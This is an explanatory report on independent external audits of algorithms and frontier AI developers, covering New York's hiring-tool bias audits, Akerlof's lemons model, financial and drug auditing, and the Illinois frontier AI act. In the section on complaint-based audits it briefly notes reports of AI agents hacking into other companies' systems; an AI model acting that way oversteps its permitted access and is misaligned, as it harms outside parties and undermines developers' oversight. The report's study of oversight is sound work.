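# Independent external audits of algorithms and what they borrow from other fields

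## What an external audit is

An external audit is an examination of an organization, or something it makes, by outsiders. The auditors compare what they find with a stated criterion and report a conclusion, usually to readers who could not easily check for themselves. Shareholders have relied on audits of company accounts since the nineteenth century, and safety auditors inspect workplaces, food producers and airlines. Since the mid-2010s, researchers, companies and lawmakers have been trying to extend the practice to algorithms, from software that ranks job applicants to the most capable general-purpose AI models.

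### One audit, taken apart

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2026) describes one such audit. The auditor was BABL AI, a firm in Iowa City, and the auditee, the company examined, was Eightfold AI, which makes AI Interviewer. In this product, a large language model (software trained on large amounts of text to produce text) generates interview questions from the job description and the candidate's résumé, and a synthetic voice reads them aloud. Another language model then scores the transcript from 0 to 5 on each item of a rubric, and the hiring manager sees only the average.

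An audit needs a criterion, something to hold the findings against. BABL AI drew up its own list to match the city's law, and at the core of the list is a piece of arithmetic. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines the number that every bias audit must contain:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of a group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

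The auditor calculates this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If the tool produces scores, the auditor uses the share of each group scoring above the median instead of the selection rate. In an audit that PwC (2026) published of a tool for its own recruiting, applicants of two or more races had a selection rate of 86.22% and Asian applicants had a rate of 70.27%, which gives an impact ratio of 0.81. That is just above 0.80, the threshold in the four-fifths rule, which *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes as the dominant legal test for adverse impact in the United States.

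Eightfold itself ran the tests of AI Interviewer in May 2026. BABL AI reviewed documents, interviewed Eightfold's employees, observed some of the analysis, and examined samples of the test data. To test for sex differences, Eightfold used real interviews from 2025 with 1,250 men and 395 women, and the impact ratio for women was 0.99. It had too few real interviews to test for race, so it had a language model play candidates with personas such as "anxious" and "evasive", and signaled race only through the candidate's name. The lowest impact ratio for any racial group was 0.963. Invented names may not reveal much about how real applicants are treated. BABL AI told readers about this problem but left its opinion unchanged.

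The audit's concluding opinion was a "PASS" on disparate impact, governance and risk assessment. BABL AI's criteria allow ratios below 0.8 if Eightfold justifies them, so a tool with quite unequal results could in principle pass if the company had measured and explained them. BABL AI stated that it had not certified the model as "bias-free". Employers, job applicants and the city rely on the report, and employers must post a summary of the results before they use the tool. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law does not require employers to take any particular action in response to a low ratio, though other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

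Criteria can also change. The four-fifths rule comes from federal guidelines of 1978, and on June 9, 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that those guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the civil rights statute behind them. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles job discrimination, plans to rescind its interpretive rules on the subject. The National Law Review reported that the agency's agenda projected final action for November 2026 and that no final rule had yet appeared. New York's rule has its own definition of the impact ratio and sets no pass mark, so auditors there could still calculate the ratio without the federal guidelines, but they would lose the benchmark that gives 0.8 its meaning.

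### First, second and third parties

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the three conventional types of audit. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own products, as the ethics teams of AI companies do. In a second-party audit, a customer or someone the customer hires examines the supplier, usually to make sure it keeps to the contract. A city that tests facial recognition software for bias before buying it would be an example. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent auditor has the specific task of conducting the audit and typically follows existing standards.

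Researchers disagree on what makes an audit "external". Raji and colleagues define external oversight as oversight by people with no employment or contractual tie to the company. BABL AI audited Eightfold under a contract, so by their definitions its audit was third-party but internal. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) nearly reverses the terms, using "external" for auditors the company hires and "third-party" for those it does not.

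| Who does the checking | Raji and colleagues | Cen and Alur |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own staff | First-party, internal | Internal |
| An outside firm under contract to the company, such as BABL AI | Third-party, but not external | External |
| A journalist or non-profit with no contract | External oversight, not conventionally an audit | Third-party |

The disagreement is about whether an audit becomes a different kind of check when the auditee pays for it. People who answer that differently will want to use the reassuring word for different auditors.

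From here on, "external audit" and "third-party audit" both mean an audit by someone who is neither the auditee nor its customer, even if the auditee pays for it. BABL AI's work fits this definition. An auditor is independent to the extent that it is free from interests and pressures that would favor a particular conclusion. Being a third party does not guarantee any independence.

New York's rule disqualifies anyone from serving as an independent auditor who helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, has an employment relationship with the employer or vendor during the audit, or has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. But employers don't have to publish the auditor's name. PwC attributes its audit only to "an independent entity", so applicants can't check whether the auditor meets these criteria.

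### What is not an audit

An evaluation measures what a model does. *Audit Cards* (2025) defines it as the underlying assessment that someone runs on the model during an audit. In the Eightfold case, the company's staff did the evaluation by running the interviews and computing the rates, and BABL AI then audited it by checking the results, and the procedures behind them, against its criteria. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, add a third term, verification, for confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, suggests that "evaluation" or "assurance" may be a better word than "audit" when a product team tests its own work.

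*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the literature on AI audits, sets three conditions for an audit: independent auditors, systematic adherence to a standard or certification, and evaluation of the whole system and its risks. Researchers often ignore these conditions. Over half of the documents in the review specify no explicit auditor role, and fewer than 5% refer to an established standard. Over 66% are concepts or proposals, which explains some of the gap. Still, the word "audit" in a paper's title is weak evidence that an audit took place. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) deliberately avoids the word because it sounds retrospective and punitive, and instead uses "assurance" for a continuing, possibly voluntary process of improvement. In this report, "assurance" means only the degree of confidence that an audit's conclusion entitles a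 reader to have.

An impact assessment is an open-ended examination of how a system might affect people, usually done by the organization that wants the system. Canada's federal institutions, for instance, complete a questionnaire with 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation before they put an automated decision system into production. Cen and Alur list these assessments among legally required audits. Raji and colleagues separate them from audits because they are more loosely defined and broader in scope than a comparison with stated expectations. This report uses "audit" in the narrower sense.

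An audit can lead to certification. Vendors, for example, undergo audits to earn a fair-trade label and are then certified as meeting the standard. Companies have an interest in making weaker assurances look like certificates. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, claimed to be fully accurate across demographic groups, as measured by a method it credited to the American Civil Liberties Union. Raji and colleagues point out that this claim did not address the legal objections to how the company had obtained its pictures of faces.

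Journalists and academics also investigate algorithms without the company's consent. They may create fake users, ask real users to donate their data, or reverse-engineer the software. Many of them call this auditing, and the word's history supports them. Mökander (2023) explains in *Auditing of AI* that in the social sciences, an "audit study" is a field experiment in which researchers vary one characteristic of the people they send out and watch what happens. For a study published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with similar résumés under different names, and those with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback than those with black-sounding names. Investigations of this kind tend to be adversarial, whereas professional audits exist largely to produce comfort, in the view of the accounting scholar Michael Power, whom Mökander cites.

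In this report, an "outside investigation" is one in which the investigators see only what any outsider could see. The company cannot negotiate its scope or withhold its results. The investigator's profession does not determine whether the work is an audit or an outside investigation. In 2020, a research team examined pymetrics, a company that screened job candidates, in what the team called a "cooperative audit". Pymetrics employees briefed the researchers, helped them with the code and supplied the information they asked for. According to *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025), one of the team's questions was whether the company had correctly implemented its own test against the four-fifths rule, which is a stated criterion, so the work was an audit.

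### Why reading the code is not enough

In ordinary software a programmer writes the rules, and might decide, for example, that three years of experience earn ten points in a hiring filter. In a machine learning system the programmer writes a procedure that finds the rules from examples. Suppose the examples are past applicants, each with a list of numbers $x_1,\dots,x_n$ (years of experience, number of previous jobs and so on) and a record of how well they did once hired. A simple model computes a score $s = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n$, and training adjusts the weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$ until the scores match the records as closely as possible. Under New York's rule, the defining feature of a covered tool is that a computer identifies, at least in part, the inputs and their relative importance. A large language model works on the same principle, with text as its input and billions of weights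 in many layers.

The code of such a system contains the formula and the training procedure, but what the system does depends on the weights. Two systems with identical code and different weights can rank the same applicants in opposite orders. An auditor can learn a good deal by reading five weights, but when there are billions, a single weight means almost nothing by itself. Even the short formula can mislead. It may have no term for sex and still give women lower scores if it includes something that differs between men and women, such as years of unbroken employment. Whether that happens depends on who applies, and the code doesn't contain that information. Eightfold's product adds a rubric that a language model writes and job descriptions that each employer can change. So an auditor has to run the system and examine its output, or examine records of someone else running it.

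### Where the proposal came from

Social scientists have used audit studies since the 1950s, often to detect racial and gender discrimination. In 2014, Sandvig and colleagues applied the idea to software in the article *Auditing Algorithms*. Over the next few years, academics, reporters and civil society groups tested systems for online advertising, tenant screening, criminal justice and hiring. The 2018 Gender Shades study, which tested software that classifies faces by gender, is among the best known of these audits. Raji and colleagues credit such third parties with successful lawsuits, congressional hearings and the recall or redesign of some systems. Most of these auditors worked from outside the company, with no right to see information it kept private.

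By April 2020, more than 80 organizations, including AI companies, had published AI principles. That month, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020), whose 59 authors included some at OpenAI and Google, argued that principles do little for outsiders who cannot tell whether anyone is keeping them. It called on developers to make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that people can assess using evidence and arguments. Third-party auditing, modeled on finance and air travel, was one of its ten recommendations. Developers have fair reasons to keep trade secrets, personal data and dangerous details from the public, but they can also use these reasons as a convenient excuse to evade scrutiny. An auditor with privileged and secured access could check a claim against the private material without making that material public.

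Brundage and colleagues suggested that the auditor might be a body with government backing and the power to impose sanctions, a set of government agencies, or a private expert organization. A company might also audit itself and disclose some of the results. Brundage and colleagues were unsure whether licensing auditors would be feasible, and they acknowledged that nobody had yet established techniques for auditing AI systems. They recommended a task force to study how to conduct and fund such audits.

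New York passed its hiring law the following year, and by then large accounting firms were offering AI audits to their clients. In January 2026, Brundage, some of his 2020 co-authors and many new ones published a much more specific plan for auditing frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. They would have deep access to non-public information, and each audit would provide one of four levels of assurance. Brundage and colleagues concede that this requires meaningful standards to audit against. In June 2026, BABL AI told readers of the Eightfold report that algorithm auditing still had no generally accepted standards.

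## Why fields that depend on experts use outside auditors

People who buy shares in a company cannot inspect its books themselves. The managers know far more about the accounts than they do, and have fair reasons to keep some details from competitors, such as what each customer pays. Most investors could not understand the books anyway. The managers also benefit when the accounts look good, since their pay and sometimes their jobs depend on it.

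Outside auditing makes most sense when a company has confidential information, the details are hard to understand, and the managers have a stake in the answer. If any of these conditions is missing, there is usually a cheaper option. A company with nothing confidential could publish everything, and readers could judge the details without help if they were easy to understand. If the managers had no stake in the answer, investors could ask them. An auditor has the expertise to read the confidential material and, ideally, no stake in what it shows.

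Brundage and colleagues think frontier developers are in much the same position as those managers. An outsider who could see what developers keep private about, say, biological or chemical weapons would need to know both the science and the software to judge whether the safeguards work.

### How careful companies lose money

Suppose that ten companies sell software for ranking job applicants. Five of them test it thoroughly, which brings their costs to \$85 per license. The other five skip the tests and spend \$55. An employer would pay up to \$100 for tested software and \$60 for untested software, but all ten companies make the same claims and employers cannot tell them apart. An employer choosing blindly has an even chance of getting either kind, and so will pay at most

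$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 100 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 60 = 80.$$

At \$80, the careful companies lose \$5 on every license and the careless ones make \$25. The careful companies then leave the market or stop testing. Once employers realize that only untested software is left, the price drops to \$60. Some employers would still pay \$100 for tested software, which costs \$85 to make, but nobody sells it.

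Starting with a larger share of careful companies does not make the market much safer. If that share is $s$, employers will pay $60 + 40s$, which covers the cost of testing when $s$ is at least 62.5%. But any one of the ten companies can save \$30 per license by dropping its tests, which lowers the price all ten receive by only \$4.

If an auditor whom employers trust charges the equivalent of \$5 per license, a careful company can sell at \$100 and keep \$10, while a careless one keeps \$5. Being careful is then more profitable. If the audit cost more than \$10 per license, careful companies would make more money by dropping both the tests and the audit.

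The argument comes from Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, whose example was used cars. In his model the market can disappear altogether. Car quality $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at $x$ and a buyer values the same car at $1.5x$, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price $p$, only owners whose cars are worth $p$ or less to them will sell. The average quality on offer is therefore $p/2$, and the average car is worth

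$$1.5 \times \frac{p}{2} = 0.75\,p$$

to a buyer, which is less than the price. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the better cars on offer then disappear too. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business it drives out, as well as whatever the cheated buyers lose.

Akerlof chose used cars because they are easy to picture, and he did not claim the example was realistic. People do buy used cars, and part of his point was that institutions develop to deal with the problem. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), which gave him a share of that year's economics prize, noted that economists had used such models to explain many institutions, especially contracts. Akerlof's own examples include guarantees, brand names and the licensing of doctors and barbers. He also mentions shoppers in Indian bazaars, who picked through their rice for stones that sellers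 had added on purpose, and a 1963 Indian law that put about 85% of the country's exports under some form of quality control.

Most of these remedies depend on the buyer eventually learning how good the product is. A buyer can see stones in rice. A guarantee is useful if the buyer can tell that the product has failed, and a brand name lets a disappointed customer choose another brand next time. But when a faulty hiring tool ranks an applicant too low, the applicant gets the same rejection as anyone else who is turned down, and the employer never sees how that person would have done in the job. If quality stays hidden even after the sale, someone has to check it.

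When sellers can prove their quality, the best ones do. Buyers then start to assume the worst about sellers who stay silent, which gives the next-best sellers a reason to prove their quality too. Economics lecture notes from MIT call this the full disclosure principle and describe it as roughly the inverse of the lemons principle. Brundage and colleagues hope audits will have this effect on frontier AI developers. They argue that responsible developers currently spend more on safety, while less cautious rivals can make similar claims and spend less. The effect on developers is a prediction from the theory, and it would be hard to measure without the audits they propose.

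The argument has a weak spot when applied to algorithms. In the example, employers pay \$40 more for tested software because the tests benefit them. If the tests mainly protect applicants, employers may pay nothing extra, even for software that an auditor has verified. Auditing would then show which software had been tested, but testing would not be profitable. New York's hiring law deals with this by making the audit a condition of using the tool.

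Careless companies can also hurt competitors who did nothing wrong. In 2008 a Chinese producer sold baby formula contaminated with melamine, and thousands of babies went to the hospital. Brundage and colleagues describe at least a decade of distrust of Chinese milk products in general. The same thing happens in Akerlof's model, where buyers who can't tell sellers apart judge each one by the average.

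### A financial audit, step by step

The most familiar kind of audit checks a company's financial statements. Throughout the Middle Ages, auditors examined the honesty of people who handled money, but Mökander dates the modern form to 1844, when the British Parliament required directors of joint-stock companies to give investors audited statements. Ownership had separated from management, so shareholders needed a way to hold managers to account.

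An audit of a bicycle maker with a net income of \$10 million begins with the **engagement**. The audit firm checks that it has no disqualifying ties to the company, and the two sides agree in writing on what the audit will cover and what the managers must supply. The managers prepare the financial statements and remain responsible for them, and the auditor compares them with accounting standards, which are the criterion. Auditors of companies that sell shares to the American public follow rules from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). In August 2010 the board adopted eight standards on the core of the process (reproduced in Justia, 2010), covering audit risk, planning, supervision, materiality, finding risks, responding to them, evaluating the results and gathering evidence.

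Next comes the **risk assessment**, in which the auditor works out where the statements are most likely to be wrong. If the sales managers get a bonus for reaching an annual target, for instance, they may record January's sales in December. Textbooks often express the reasoning as a product:

$$\text{audit risk} = \text{risk of a material misstatement} \times \text{detection risk}$$

Audit risk is the chance that the auditor approves statements that are seriously wrong, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss an error. Suppose the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5% and thinks there is a 50% chance that the December sales contain a serious error. The tests must then have no more than a 10% chance of missing it. The percentages are judgments, so the calculation mostly helps auditors decide where to work harder.

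Whether an error is serious depends on its **materiality**, meaning whether it is large or important enough to matter to the reader. The PCAOB's *AS 2105* (2010) takes its test from the Supreme Court. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have seen it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. According to Mondaq's *New SEC Release on Materiality in Financial Statements*, many auditors traditionally treated errors below 5% of net income as immaterial, which would be \$500,000 for the bicycle maker. In a bulletin printed in the Federal Register (1999), the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, accepted a percentage as a first step but asked for an analysis of everything else that is relevant. An error of \$100,000 is small for this company, but it could matter a great deal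 if it turned a year's loss into a profit.

Managers can also judge a large error to be immaterial. Acito, Burks and Johnson, in *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, read letters between the SEC and companies about accounting errors. In most of the cases they reviewed, managers called the error immaterial although it exceeded 5% of earnings, often by a lot and in more than one period. The managers tended to acknowledge this openly and give their reasons. These cases may not be typical, since they had all led to correspondence with the regulator, but they suggest that companies treat the 5% rule as fairly flexible.

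The bicycle maker may have made 40,000 payments during the year, too many for anyone to check individually, so the auditor relies on **sampling**. One use of a sample is to **test internal controls**, the company's own procedures for preventing and catching errors. Say that every payment needs a second signature. The auditor picks 45 payments at random and finds a second signature on all of them. If 5% of all payments lacked one, the chance of drawing 45 good ones would be

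$$0.95^{45} \approx 0.10,$$

so the auditor can be about 90% confident that the control fails less than 5% of the time. With a reliable control, the auditor can check fewer individual transactions. With an unreliable one, the auditor checks more, or looks for evidence elsewhere.

Much of the best evidence in a financial audit comes from outside the company. The PCAOB has separate standards for confirmation, inventories and inquiries to the client's lawyer. In a confirmation, the auditor writes directly to a bank to ask what it holds for the company, or to a customer to ask what it owes. To deceive the auditor about its bank balance, a company would have to forge the reply or get help from someone at the bank.

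Finally, the auditor adds up the errors, estimates how many more there are in the items not sampled, asks the managers for corrections and gives an **opinion**. In a clean opinion, the auditor states that the financial statements are fairly presented in all material respects. The auditor can also make an exception for a particular problem, conclude that the statements as a whole are misleading, or decline to give an opinion because there was too little evidence. In none of these cases does the auditor judge whether the company is a good investment. A clean opinion gives only reasonable assurance, though much of the public takes it for a guarantee against fraud.

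Brundage and colleagues suggest that, in an audit of a frontier developer, system cards could take the place of financial statements, and the developer's safety and security measures could take the place of internal controls. A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model's behavior and risks. The comparison with internal controls works fairly well, because an auditor could sample a developer's release decisions and check that the required people had approved them, much as with the signatures. Treating system cards like financial statements is harder. Accounting standards specify what a company's statements must contain, so an auditor can spot what is missing. System cards vary a great deal, and sometimes developers don't even name the outside evaluators they mention. An auditor would also have less to confirm with third parties. The bank has its own record of the bicycle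 maker's balance, but usually only the developer has a full record of how it tested its model.

### Thirteen ways to arrange an audit

Financial auditing is one of many kinds of audit. Raji and colleagues compared 13 audit schemes, nearly all of them American, by how auditors find their targets and set the scope, how independent they are, what they may see, what qualifications they need and what happens after the audit. Two are first-party: companies' audits of their own software quality, and an Environmental Protection Agency policy that reduces penalties for violations that companies find and report themselves. One, which covers confectionery suppliers, is second-party, and the other ten are third-party.

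| Subject of the audit | Which cases | Who chooses and pays the auditor | What the auditor can use | Must results be public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications products on sale | Random | Auditee | Laboratory tests | No |
| Medical devices | By risk | Auditee | Site visits, documents | No |
| Children's products | All | Auditee | Laboratory tests | No |
| Organic labeling | All | Auditee | Site visits | No |
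| Financial statements | All | Auditee | Site visits, statements, governance frameworks | No |
| California greenhouse gas reports | All | Auditee | Site visits, emissions and product data, interviews | Yes |
| Aviation whistleblower reports | By complaint | Regulator | Documents | No |
| Clinical trials | By complaint | Regulator | Site visits, patient records | No |
| Drugs on sale | By risk or complaint | Regulator | Post-approval studies, clinical trials | Yes |
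| Nursing homes | All | Regulator | Site visits, clinical records, surveys, interviews | Yes |

In six of the ten audit schemes, the auditee chooses and pays a private auditor. All six require accredited auditors, and two of them, for financial statements and greenhouse gases, also require rotation so that the same auditor doesn't stay with a client indefinitely. In the other four, a public agency does the audit. Five of the six private schemes apply to everyone or select by risk, while three of the four public ones depend at least partly on complaints, which Raji and colleagues attribute to limited public capacity. Industry funding allows private auditors to cover a whole industry, but it is also the obvious reason to doubt them.

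Raji and colleagues put more weight on access. They write that every scheme in the survey gives auditors some access to confidential information, whereas third parties who examine AI products have struggled to get any. They overstate the contrast a little. For telecommunications and children's products, the only access listed is laboratory testing, and a laboratory can learn a lot about a toy by taking it apart without ever seeing the manufacturer's files. The schemes for nursing homes, greenhouse gases and company accounts come closest to what auditors of frontier developers would need, because they let the auditor enter the premises and read the records.

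The survey's answers on publicity should also be read with care. The survey records no disclosure requirement for audits of financial statements, yet Raji and colleagues mention elsewhere that anyone can look up audit reports in the SEC's public database. They chose the 13 schemes as examples, so "six out of ten" applies to their selection, not to audits in general. They call their evidence selective and incomplete, and they count government inspections as audits, which some readers would not.

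Even so, the survey shows that calling a review an "audit" doesn't guarantee its independence. Raji and colleagues think an audit may be no different in practice from a company checking itself if the company chooses and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may look at, and doesn't have to do much about the findings.

### Rules that followed disasters, and one that did not

American drug regulation is the standard example of rules that came too late. In the 1930s, doctors safely used sulfanilamide tablets and powder to treat streptococcal infections. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company reported in June 1937 that customers in the southern states wanted the drug in liquid form. The company's chief chemist found that it dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory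 tested the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance. The law did not require toxicity tests, and nobody did any before Massengill sent out 633 shipments.

More than 100 people in 15 states died. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* gives the toll as 71 adults and 34 children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigned nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to the search and recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons. It could seize the product only because the name "elixir" implied that the liquid contained alcohol. It didn't, so the FDA could charge the company with misbranding. Ballentine writes that there would have been no violation if Massengill had called it a "solution".

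Reformers had already proposed the drug laws that Congress passed in 1938 and 1962, but it took disasters to get the votes. Most of the arguments over replacing the 1906 law had been resolved by 1937, but the bill stalled until deaths prompted Congress to pass it the next year. In 1962, birth defects caused by the drug thalidomide in Europe helped push through another pending bill.

Akerlof's lemons model assumes that the seller knows the product's quality and the buyer doesn't. But Massengill's chemist did not know that the elixir was poisonous, although published studies had already reported that diethylene glycol was toxic. An auditor who only checked the accuracy of the company's records would have confirmed that the elixir had a pleasant flavor without finding the poison. A duty to test it for toxicity would have saved those patients. Brundage and colleagues point out that AI developers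 don't fully understand the risks of their own systems either, so an audit that only verifies their claims will miss whatever they never thought to examine.

In 1919, President Wilson proposed that the Commerce Department license pilots and inspect aircraft, but Congress took no action, according to *FAA History*. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926. Aviation industry leaders had urged it to act because they believed the airplane "could not reach its full commercial potential" without federal safety standards, according to *A Brief History of the Federal Aviation Administration*. Under the act, the government licensed pilots, certified aircraft and investigated accidents.

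The leaders' reasoning fits Akerlof's model well. A nervous passenger in 1926 could not tell a well-maintained plane from a bad one and could take the train instead, so careful operators lost business because of careless ones. The people at risk were also the airlines' customers, which gave the airlines a reason to reassure them. Most of the people whom an algorithm could harm, such as rejected applicants or the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack, are not the developer's customers, so developers have less to gain from reassuring them. Some frontier developers have still invited outside testers, but they face less of the commercial pressure that united the airlines.

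Aviation avoided the usual pattern only briefly. According to the FAA, the approach of jet airliners and a series of midair collisions led to the 1958 law that created the agency. The early start gave the government an inspection system that it could tighten after each accident, but it didn't prevent those accidents or later failures such as the Boeing 737 MAX.

### How far the analogy holds

People who doubt that auditing will carry over to machine learning can point to the field's lack of agreed standards. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) contrasts AI with finance and health care, where auditors have standardized tools, metrics and procedures. Health care regulators also specify what documentation a company must keep and update. AI developers often regard such record-keeping as optional and a waste of time, so an auditor may find that the evidence was never written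 down.

Accountants can measure unrelated errors in money, add them up, and compare the total with a threshold such as 5% of income. Auditors of algorithms have no common unit for problems as different as an unfair ranking and a leaked password, so they have to decide case by case what is material. The four-fifths rule in hiring was a partial substitute, but it is now in doubt.

A company's annual accounts describe a year that is over, and an aircraft's certificate covers a fixed design, but AI developers change their models constantly. Brundage and colleagues report that updates made during testing have invalidated evaluators' results, and they warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

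Auditors in established fields also have a good idea of what tends to go wrong, because those fields have long records of past failures. Food safety rests on more than a century of research, and airlines must report accidents and serious incidents. Databases of AI incidents are much more recent, and some insurers exclude AI-related harms from coverage because the risks are so new and poorly understood.

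The usual reply is that the other fields also started without standards or bodies to certify auditors. Britain required audited accounts in 1844, and the first professional bodies to certify accountants came later. In the United States, the government carried out its first official airworthiness inspection, of a Stinson Detroiter, on December 7, 1926. The first Air Commerce Regulations came out 24 days later, according to the FAA's dates. Mature fields also keep revising their standards. In 2024 the PCAOB sent the SEC new rules for auditors who use software to analyze a company's records (SEC, 2024), and another revision of its *AS 2101*, on planning an audit, takes effect on December 15, 2026.

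Auditors learned much of what they now know by auditing, which is a good reason not to delay audits until the standards are ready. That doesn't show that the early audits were any good. Standards and records of failure accumulate with time, but products will stay unstable because of how developers work, unless auditors find a way to keep up with the changes or developers agree to make fewer of them. Auditors of algorithms may also have less time to learn from their mistakes than accountants, who had more than a century, because the capabilities of frontier models change noticeably within a year.

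Mökander calls the comparison with finance useful but warns that an analogy can carry unnoticed assumptions from one field into another, such as the assumption that even a poor audit is better than none. He notes that safety audits can turn into box-ticking, which gives people a false sense of security and can make accidents more likely. Financial auditing also has a mixed record, as the collapse of the energy company Enron showed.

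The hiring software example shows roughly how strict an audit has to be. The audit costs \$5 per license, and passing it raises the price from \$60 to \$100, so a careless company gains by applying if its chance of passing is better than 5 in 40, or one in eight. If auditors are more lenient than that, careless companies start to apply, some pass, and employers learn to trust the certificate less. If every company passes, the price returns to \$80, and the careful companies, which now pay for the audit as well as the tests, lose \$10 on each license instead of \$5.

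## What makes a company undergo an audit

Eightfold had its interviewing software audited because New York City law barred employers from using it otherwise. Pymetrics let researchers examine its hiring software in 2020, before the city had passed that law. The reason for an audit affects which companies auditors get to examine and how much say those companies have over the terms.

### Four ways an audit starts

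Some laws require every company of a certain kind to be audited, usually once a year. Companies that sell shares to the public, for example, must have their accounts audited whether or not anyone suspects them of wrongdoing. This means a careless company can't avoid an audit by keeping quiet, and being audited doesn't make a company look guilty. The drawback is that auditors spend much of their time on companies with nothing seriously wrong, and those companies usually pay for it.

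A regulator that can't examine every company may choose which ones to audit by risk, as in the American scheme for medical devices. It then needs some sign of danger that it can see before the audit. If the sign is a poor one, dangerous companies go unaudited and nobody discovers the mistake. The regulator can check for this by also auditing a few companies at random. Suppose it audits 40 companies that look risky and 10 chosen at random from the rest. If three of those 10 have serious problems, then perhaps 30% of the companies it thought safe have them too. A sample of 10 gives only a rough estimate, but it is enough to show that the sign is unreliable.

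Complaints and accidents are cheaper to act on, because other people do the searching, and most of the public schemes that Raji and colleagues surveyed rely on them at least partly. The trouble is that the number of complaints depends on more than the amount of harm:

$$\text{complaints} = \text{harms} \times \text{share that victims notice} \times \text{share of those that they report}$$

Suppose one hiring tool wrongly rejects 100 people. It shows applicants their scores, so half of those people notice the mistake, and a fifth of those who notice complain, producing 10 complaints. A second tool wrongly rejects 1,000 people and tells them nothing. Only 5% of them suspect the software, and a tenth of those complain, producing five complaints. A regulator that chooses whom to audit by counting complaints will audit the first tool, although the second wrongly rejected ten times as many people.

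These numbers are invented, but the problem is familiar in medicine, where doctors report only a small share of their patients' side effects. A single doctor may well connect a new drug with a rash that appears within the hour, but will find it much harder to notice a slightly higher rate of heart attacks among elderly patients. Rejected job applicants know even less than patients, who at least know they took the drug.

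Relying on companies to report their own accidents can bias audits against the careful ones. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported their AI agents hacking into other companies' systems. If every report led to an audit, a developer that monitors its agents closely and catches eight out of 10 incidents would face twice as many audits as a rival that catches four out of 40. Regulators can reduce this bias by rewarding disclosure, as the Environmental Protection Agency does, and by protecting employees who report what their employer has missed.

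Finally, a company can agree to an audit that no law requires, often because a customer or an insurer insists. Businesses that buy cloud software routinely ask the seller for an auditor's report on its security, and American fire insurers began paying for laboratory tests of electrical equipment in the 1890s. Insurers care about accidents because they pay for them. But they pay only for harms that the company is liable for and the policy covers, and the policy may not cover AI. Customers mostly care about harm to themselves, so they have little reason to ask for an audit on behalf of applicants the algorithm rejects.

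### Audits by agreement

Frontier developers have also invited outside assessments without obvious pressure from customers. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In this report's terms, the work was closer to an evaluation than an audit. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

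METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it had negotiated the right to tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers are better off with the assessment than without it, but they have to take the reasoning largely on trust. A company that dislikes such terms can also decline to be assessed.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to place evaluators from several independent organizations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices and report incidents. Aswad (2026) asks in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether this approach will create meaningful oversight.

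Other companies' leaders have called for embedded evaluators too. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organizations welcomed those calls in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They set out conditions for making the arrangement credible, such as giving evaluators full editorial control and not making any payment depend on the findings. The signatories want all frontier developers to take part, but the letter isn't binding. The full disclosure principle suggests that competition may still push them to, since each developer that admits evaluators makes the others' silence look worse. But the principle assumes that readers can tell a thorough assessment from a superficial one, which is difficult when much of it is redacted.

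### The Illinois act

Illinois is the first American state to require frontier developers to undergo outside audits. The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York already regulate the same kind of developer, but the law firm Cooley points out that neither state's frontier law requires an independent audit of compliance.

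The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* selects companies by risk, requiring every "large frontier developer", and no other company, to undergo an audit. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun to train a "frontier model" and that, together with its affiliates, took in more than \$500 million the previous year. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations.

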